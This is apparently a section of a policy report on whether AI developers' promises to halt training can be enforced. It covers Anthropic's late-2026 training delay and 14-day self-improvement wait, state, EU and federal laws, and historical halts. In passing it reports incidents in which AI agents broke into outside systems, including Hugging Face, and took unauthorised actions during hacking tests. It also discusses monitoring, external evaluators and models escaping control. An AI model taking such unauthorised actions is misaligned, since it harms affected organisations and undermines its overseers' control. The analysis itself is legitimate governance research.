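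OpenAI now wants rules for that larger decision that bind its rivals too. In the post that mentioned the competitive disadvantage of its pauses, it proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

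## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no incident had prompted the delay, whereas several of OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by OpenAI's own agents. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, so the delay is also an early sign of how a listed AI developer treats safety when investors are watching the share price.

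### What stopped and what continued

Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company would use the extra weeks mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

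Anthropic continued its research on more capable models and kept selling existing ones. But it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also held back the full internal use of one frontier model.

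In recent months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others were now joining them, including several senior leaders. Amodei said the delay had helped free people for this work, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

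Anthropic had already halted some training earlier in the year. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability. It then stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Amodei's only stated condition for the November delay was that Anthropic be satisfied with its progress, which gives outsiders no criteria to check.

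### Fourteen days before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer.

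Researchers can still use older models during each 14-day wait, so it sets research back by less than 14 days. Suppose an old model lets them work twice as fast as they would without AI, and a new one three times as fast. During the wait they complete 28 days' worth of unaided research, whereas the new model would have let them complete 42. Once they can use the new model, they need less than five days to do the missing 14 days' worth.

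Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold, estimated the total effect of such waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He put the median delay at about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, assuming Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

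Amodei recommended that an industry-wide law require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expected this to delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. He generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

The Straits Times took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors, which may be part of the reason. A simpler explanation is that a company that waits alone falls behind its American competitors, whereas a law would make them all wait too.

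The 14-day wait is closer to a conditional halt commitment than the six-week delay is. It has a trigger, an activity that must stop and a release condition, though that condition is only that 14 days pass, whether or not anyone has found the model safe. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it owes no penalty if it breaks the rule. But the dates are easy to check. In September, Amodei (2026) had promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, partly so that they could verify whether the company was keeping its commitments. An evaluator with that access could compare the date a model finished training with the date researchers first used it.

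### Whether a written rule required the delay

A few weeks before the essay, Constantin reports, Anthropic said it had met a trigger in its written policy, the threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the change.

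Reaching that threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't include a pause among the measures planned for that point. The policy's two mandatory delays also depend on competitors, and neither seems to have applied.

One of Anthropic's two conditional halt commitments applies only when the company is clearly in the lead, but Amodei wrote in his essay that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The other commitment requires strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can contain the risk, which would be difficult to show for OpenAI after the summer's break-ins.

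The evidence suggests that the delay was discretionary. Amodei cited neither duty when he explained it, and described it as a choice Anthropic had made "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The closest provision in the policy is the statement that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

The delay is better evidence of willingness to halt than a halt required by a rule would be, because management stopped work it was free to continue and said there had been no accident. The delay also went further than Amodei had promised in September, when he committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, admitting the evaluators, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

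But Anthropic chose this delay and can end it whenever it is satisfied. The company could begin pretraining in January with its security half finished without breaking any rule. Its 2023 policy would have required a pause if a model came close to a danger threshold without adequate security. In November the company again judged its safeguards inadequate for the next model and waited, but this time no written rule would have stopped it from going ahead.

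Amodei also made a much larger conditional promise, almost in passing. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise takes effect only if people at Anthropic stop believing this, and their company depends on their continuing to believe it. Nobody outside Anthropic could establish that they had changed their minds.

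### The pressure from the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion at $83 a share. The shares dipped below that price in the week before the essay. This gave Anthropic an obvious reason to avoid announcing a delay to its next product.

Anthropic's prospectus allowed for a training delay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These statements would make it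 harder for shareholders to claim that a delay surprised them, but they don't require the company to delay training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from other parts of the filing that Anthropic did not intend to slow down unless the industry did so together. In his reading, the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors it would lose to rivals without it. If he is right, a month later Anthropic began slowing the process its business depended on, though only by two weeks per model.

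Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Even if Anthropic had received all $81 billion from the offering, it would have had $212 billion, just over a quarter of that commitment. Existing holders sold some of the shares, so the actual total was lower. The rest has to come from future sales, borrowing or new investors, all of which are easier to obtain with a leading model.

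Public shareholders have little direct power over that choice. The founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Shareholders can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but they cannot vote in managers who would train faster.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. As with Facebook's rise on news of its $5 billion penalty, this suggests that investors did not expect the restriction to do much harm. It is weak evidence, however, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a summary of the press coverage, the company confirmed a result against one type of encryption on 1 December but said it had no practical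 consequences for current security.

One good day on the market also doesn't test the harder case, in which investors compare a delayed model with a competitor's that customers can already buy. Before the offering, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

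### Costly, too short or convenient

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the leading companies are. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that the delay should be judged together with the other costly steps, especially moving so many researchers off the teams that make models more capable.

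He also explained why a company might accept those costs and still refuse to stop. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. By their own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. A short delay can still make sense if it improves the company's own odds without giving a competitor the lead. The argument depends heavily on the leaders' estimate of their own advantage, which they have strong reasons to overrate.

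Lifland thought the delay much less important than Amodei did. In his model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while pretraining is on hold, although he suspected that this estimate was slightly too low. He preferred the 14-day rule but wanted a longer one, and favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China.

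Both men could be right, because they were measuring different things. A model that reaches customers six weeks late may cost Anthropic a good deal in sales, even if its researchers have lost only a few days. The delay might also make the weights much harder to steal, a benefit that Lifland's estimate of lost days does not measure.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the best practice that Anthropic was trying to reach, and offers for others to copy, "woefully inadequate". Amodei had claimed that Anthropic often gave up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. In February he had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at real cost. The six-week delay is a modest start toward such a pause.

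Andrew Yoon of CivAI said the pace would be "too fast" even with the longer waiting periods Amodei proposed. Germany's digital minister worried that a slowdown might hurt Europe, which is still trying to catch up.

Others wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter called Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another noted that the delay would end around when the new Congress took its seats.

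Anthropic had reasons besides safety to announce a delay. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Amodei wrote that many of its recruits had joined because it was known for some responsible practice, so it could lose staff if its reputation for safety worsened. In the p × F + L test, F was zero and L was growing, while G was the value of starting one training run six weeks sooner, so the delay may have been in Anthropic's commercial interest.

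The delay could be real even if it benefited Anthropic commercially. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei had stated it so publicly that an employee would probably expose the claim if it were false. That is a good reason to believe that pretraining did not start in November, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start then.

### Evidence that would settle the question

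The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's plans from before the decision. If they show that the data, code and chips were due to be ready in November, the delay postponed a real training run. Records of how Anthropic used the chips instead would help to estimate how much it lost. A company that uses them for work it had already scheduled for those weeks loses much less than one that leaves them idle or gives them to safety research.

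It would also help to know the intervals between Anthropic's earlier pretraining runs, because Archimedes's explanation is more likely if a gap of this length was normal. Outsiders cannot see most of these records, but the evaluators could, since Amodei's September plan covers training pipelines as well as finished models. The evaluators could also report what security standard Anthropic set for the new model and whether Anthropic had met it when pretraining began.

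There will be a test in January that outsiders can judge, at least if something goes wrong. For example, if the security work is late and a rival has just released a better model, extending the delay would lose Anthropic a measurable number of customers, and nobody could attribute the extra weeks to the original schedule.

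## Which AI halt commitments a court or regulator can enforce

Anthropic's own rules let it end its training delay at any time. California can fine a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. But the American state laws let each developer choose its own conditions for halting, and California's law also lets the developer change them later.

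### California's SB 53

SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

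A company must describe its danger thresholds and how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, but it doesn't have to promise a halt. If its framework does promise a halt, ignoring that promise is a breach. Only the state Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. Even the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, a rate that brings in $1 million about every 38 minutes.

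SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day of a continuing breach is a separate violation, which can determine whether ignoring a halt is profitable. Tarn Labs, the invented developer, would gain $100 million by ignoring a 100-day halt and lose $30 million in departing customers and staff. If the whole breach were one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, and Tarn would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay. If each day counted separately, the maximum would be $100 million, and halting would be more profitable if the chance of paying that maximum exceeded 70 per cent.

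The Attorney General might also ask a judge to order compliance. SB 53 authorizes injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, but it preserves remedies under existing law, and California's unfair competition law lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Under that law, a judge could order Tarn to follow its framework, though not to adopt a stricter one.

Tarn could avoid all this by changing the framework first. SB 53 allows changes at any time and requires a company to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose Tarn must halt if its volunteers succeed on more than ten laboratory tasks, and early results suggest they will succeed on fifteen. Read literally, the law lets Tarn raise the limit to twenty, keep training and publish the new framework and its justification up to 30 days later, and no official has the power to reject that justification.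 Tarn could not keep claiming that the limit was ten, because the law bans materially misleading statements about compliance.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Even if the law covered that policy, it required Anthropic only to publish the new text and its reasons, which Anthropic did. A company may also be able to keep its strictest promises out of the document the law covers. OpenAI has one framework for its legal duties and another, the Preparedness Framework, that contains its halt clause. If OpenAI broke that clause, its lawyers could argue that SB 53 had never applied to the clause.

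The law is more useful for finding out what companies do. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Staff who work on such risks can report violations to the Attorney General without losing their jobs, but they cannot expect a reward like the $69 million that Abbott's whistleblowers will share.

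### New York's RAISE Act

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature had wanted penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended act also adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold.

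New York's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, and courts may issue injunctions, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Injunctions could matter more than the fines, because a judge can keep increasing the penalties for disobeying a court order. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce some provisions (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). The final RAISE Act omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

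The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The negotiations that brought the act closer to SB 53 seem to have removed that halt rule. As under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, so it can probably rewrite the framework before a trigger occurs.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

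The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more to enforce. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (those that could cause large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

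The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue, and like Genzyme's revenue penalty, it grows with the company. A developer might still prefer the fine to a halt of several months, but it can also be fined for refusing an order to withdraw a model.

The Commission has much less power over training. The act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 93 does not list stopping a training run among the available measures. The Commission could order Astra off the European market, for example, but would struggle to stop OpenAI from training its successor in the United States.

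In Europe, a company gains less from rewriting its framework, because the EU AI Act itself requires it to reduce systemic risk. Many developers comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to write a framework and send the European Commission an unredacted copy of any update within five business days. xAI's promise to proceed only if a model's risks are "determined to be acceptable" also comes from the code. xAI makes that judgement first, but the Commission can disagree and act on its own judgement.

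Under the act, the Commission can also make a developer's voluntary promise legally binding if the developer offers it in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk. A promise to withhold a model until it passed a particular test could then work rather like a consent decree, and the developer could no longer amend it alone.

### False promises and the FTC

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for making deceptive public promises. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. A developer that announced a pause and secretly kept training might meet that test, although its lawyers would argue that people choose a chatbot for other reasons. The case for deception would be much weaker if the developer had openly withdrawn its promise before the condition for halting was met.

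CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and they do not establish that either company broke the law.

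The inquiry could matter most if it ended in an order like the FTC's order against Facebook. If such an order included a developer's halt promise, the developer could face penalties for breaking the promise and would need the agency's agreement to change it. But the FTC's attempt to tighten Facebook's order has already lasted more than three years, so this is a slow way to stop a dangerous model.

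### The November lawsuit and investors' claims

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

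No company could defeat this suit by rewriting its framework, because the claim does not depend on one. But under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and the risk of a future catastrophe is not obviously such a loss. The judge would also have to decide how much danger is too much, because no law sets a threshold. And the five companies have a great deal to lose and can afford to appeal for years.

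Investors can sue a listed company that misled them about something important if they lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring its own case. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the agency's charges that, after a fatal crash of a 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. If Anthropic told shareholders that it had delayed pretraining when it had not, it could face both kinds of claim.

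Cases over misleading statements to investors lead to payments after the event. They protect investors from being misled, whether or not the company was careful. A developer that tells shareholders it may continue development instead of halting, and then does so, has not misled them. The threat of a lawsuit could also make companies word their safety promises more vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a vague statement was false.

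Anthropic's shareholders have another option because it is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. A shareholder could argue that training a model without adequate security breached that duty. But courts normally accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, so the argument would probably fail unless the board had ignored the risk altogether.

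### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, would let the government stop training directly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

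The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term defined with roughly the same casualty and damage figures as in SB 53. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

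At that rate, a 100-day breach could cost Tarn $1 billion, and stopping would be cheaper if the chance of having to pay were above 7 per cent. The order would also bind Tarn as soon as the company received it, so Tarn could not profit from a delay as the Shasta ranchers did.

The emergency power has all five parts of a complete halt commitment and closely resembles the FDA's power over Abbott. But a FRONTIER order lapses unless the Secretary justifies it again, whereas Abbott stays shut until the FDA lets it reopen. The trigger is also narrow. Karnofsky wanted developers to act while a model was still some way short of a dangerous ability, when the Secretary might be unable to show that a catastrophe was "present or impending".

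The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of breach, and would let the US Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. Companies could still change their frameworks if they explained why within 30 days, but no change could remove the minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. A company could therefore delete its halt clause unless those requirements included one.

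### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the potential harm would have to exceed SB 53's casualty or damage figure.

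| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or use |
| When the government must defend it | At a hearing after the order, if the developer asks for one | Before the court issues any order |
| Who can evaluate the largest developers | Organisations licensed by the department | Organisations that certify themselves |
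| Who can raise safety standards later | Commerce Department, by regulation | Congress only |

The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not halting the model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

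Both bills would override parts of state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Calvin could be right even though the draft creates a new federal power, because it would rule out options such as the November lawsuit.

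There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because the Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who could use an emergency power to punish a company the president disliked. Hashim, though very critical of the draft, says Anthropic has already been the target of "a capricious executive branch". A court hearing would protect developers against such abuse, but the government would need strong evidence before it could stop anything, and most of that evidence would be inside the company. The FRONTIER Act addresses the risk of abuse by letting the developer challenge an order after it takes effect, and the Secretary must still justify the order.

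Hashim said Anthropic's draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, before the leak, Amodei called for stronger powers that would let governments block dangerous AI systems (Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed a separate "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

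In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- they must submit to testing and audits
- outside evaluators must have access like an employee's
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement
- the industry must pace its progress

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) describes a plan that includes blocking models that cross a danger threshold without matching safeguards. Its proponent also wants the government to be able to temporarily halt development of the most advanced systems.

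The essay also treats state laws differently from the October draft. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits when their carelessness causes harm.

A rule that blocked models without adequate safeguards would restore much of what Anthropic removed from its own policy in February. It would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would answer the company's main objection to pausing alone. However, so far there are only five principles, not a bill, and the October draft showed how much depends on details, including who has to prove what and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

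### Whether binding halts would help China or careless developers

Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he had written that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. American law could keep a Chinese company's model off the US market, but it could not realistically stop that company from training one in China.

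This objection is weaker against a halt aimed at one company. An order under the FRONTIER Act would stop one developer's model while other American companies kept working. Since Amodei himself thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the country could lose one of them for 90 days without losing much of its lead, though the halted company might suffer a large commercial loss.

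A rule that slowed every American developer would use up more of the national lead. If the United States were six months ahead, it would still be ahead after one 90-day halt across the industry, but roughly level with China after a second. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. His answer depends on how large the lead is and how well those restrictions work.

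A halt law could also favour careless developers at home, because a company that tests its model thoroughly and reports an alarming result gives the government evidence for an order, while one that barely tests may give it none. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by requiring the largest developers to give a licensed evaluator access to their records, staff and systems. The evaluator would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would have the same deadline but no licence that could be revoked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects these evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, which would benefit the developers with the most to hide.

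## What separated the halts that held from those that did not

Under the FRONTIER Act, the US government could stop an AI developer much as the FDA can stop a factory. Operators have obeyed some orders made under similar powers and defied others, and a few companies have stopped without being ordered to. Here is how eight cases compare.

| Case | Source of the duty | Trigger | Who decides it is met | Time to detect a breach | Penalty against gain | Who approves restart | What happened |
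|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta ranchers, 2022 | State order | River below 50 cfs | State board, from a public gauge | One day | $4,000 against the cost of hay and lost cattle | State board | Pumped for a week |
| Klamath district, 2022 | Federal order | Season's supply used up | Federal bureau | Hours, because the district announced its plan | Access to $20 million in aid against a season's crops | Federal bureau | Closed the canal within a day |
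| Scott Valley district, 2026 | State order | River below a set flow | State board, from a gauge | Six days | $300,000 proposed; gain unknown | State board | Allegedly diverted for ten days |
| Erie Coke, 2019 | State refusal of a permit | Repeated air violations | State agency, subject to appeal | Up to years, because the company falsified data | Closure against the plant's whole income | No restart | Ran during its appeal, closed after losing sewer service |
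| Abbott's formula plant, 2022 | Formally voluntary stop, then a consent decree | Bacteria or insanitary conditions | Abbott under FDA pressure; later a failed test or the FDA | One day for a failed test, possibly months for skipped checks | Up to $5 million a year, plus closure, against the plant's sales | FDA | Stayed shut for 109 days |
| Anthropic's promise, 2023–2026 | Company policy | Model near a danger level before safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Unknown | No fine against possibly years of delay | Anthropic | Withdrew the promise before declaring the trigger met |
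| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Company policy and management's choice | Possible critical hacking ability, then incidents | OpenAI | Unknown | No fine against weeks of delay | OpenAI | Stopped some work for days or weeks |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Management's choice | None | Anthropic | Unknown, though evaluators could check | No fine against starting six weeks sooner | Anthropic | Still waiting in early December |

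OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay held only in a weak sense, because each company chose how long to stop.

### Five explanations

The size of the penalty best explains the Shasta case, where the fine was trivial compared with what the ranchers stood to lose. The explanation is weakest for OpenAI, which stopped even though it faced no fine. Counting damage to OpenAI's reputation as a penalty would not help much, because nobody measured that damage beforehand, and an unmeasured penalty can be used to explain any halt after the fact.

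The Shasta also offers the best evidence that speed matters, since one of the association's directors said they timed their pumping to get ahead of the higher fine. The Scott Valley district fits that explanation least well. Its fines ran from the first day and the state's notice arrived within a week, yet the district allegedly broke the order again a few days later. It had not yet had to pay anything, so the date when an operator loses the money may matter more than the date when the fine starts to run.

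Abbott is the strongest evidence that a halt holds better when an outsider decides when it ends. It could restart its plant only on terms the FDA had accepted, whereas OpenAI wrote its own terms and met them within weeks. The Shasta ranchers are the strongest evidence against this, because they pumped despite a state agency's order to stop. An outsider's decision seems to affect how long a halt lasts more than whether it begins.

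Anthropic's old promise to pause is the best evidence that a measurable trigger helps a halt hold. The company's models entered a "zone of ambiguity", and the company withdrew the promise before anyone could show that it had to pause. The Klamath case fits this explanation least well, because the irrigators disputed the trigger and still closed their canal. Still, a measurable trigger makes a breach easier to prove. California lost its case against the Byron-Bethany district because it could not prove that the water had run out.

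The Klamath case best supports the last explanation, that halts held when someone could withdraw a benefit at once. Erie Coke's loss of sewer service is similar. Abbott's plant fits worst after it reopened. The FDA could have closed it again by letter when inspectors found apparent violations in December 2022, but seems to have issued only a citation. An authority may hesitate to withdraw a benefit when innocent customers would suffer.

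Of the five factors, a withdrawable benefit best separates the halts that held from those that did not, partly because the operator stands to lose a lot quickly. But the length of the halt may matter as much as any of the five. The AI developers that stopped without a fine stopped for weeks, and no operator in the eight cases halted for a year under a rule it was free to change.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

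Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgment, unlike reading a river gauge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, also thought companies' safety claims were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

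A dispute over Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company conceded the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

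METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it was very unsure of that figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With uncertainty that wide, a developer can reach a convenient conclusion without lying, which makes any promise tied to a capability threshold less credible.

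A state can force water users and factories to stop, while AI developers are mostly bound by their own policies. This makes a developer's promise of a long halt less credible, because the company can change the policy once it sees what halting costs. To a lesser extent, it also makes an actual halt more convincing, since a developer that stops when nobody can force it to has shown some willingness to stop.

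Unlike the water a rancher leaves in the Shasta, which doesn't go to a rival in another country, a pause by an American AI developer may benefit a Chinese one. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for GovAI, Alaga and Schuett considered the worry about China overblown for three reasons. They expected American pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, and US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce there. They also thought fear of the Communist Party gave Chinese companies less reason to build leading language models. The third reason is now weak, since Chinese companies regularly release such models. The first is sound for a six-week delay but not for a pause of several years. Foreign competition therefore makes a long halt considerably less credible but has little effect on the credibility of a short one.

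Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these cases, which are well known largely because someone defied an order or announced a pause. Irrigators who obeyed quietly rarely made the news, and neither did anyone who cheated without getting caught. The AI cases come from only two companies. The cases are too few and differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause with confidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

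An outsider who tests only a finished model cannot tell whether its developer stopped training when the company said it did. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives further reasons for putting outsiders inside the company. Some of the worst risks may arise while staff are using a model internally, long before its release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

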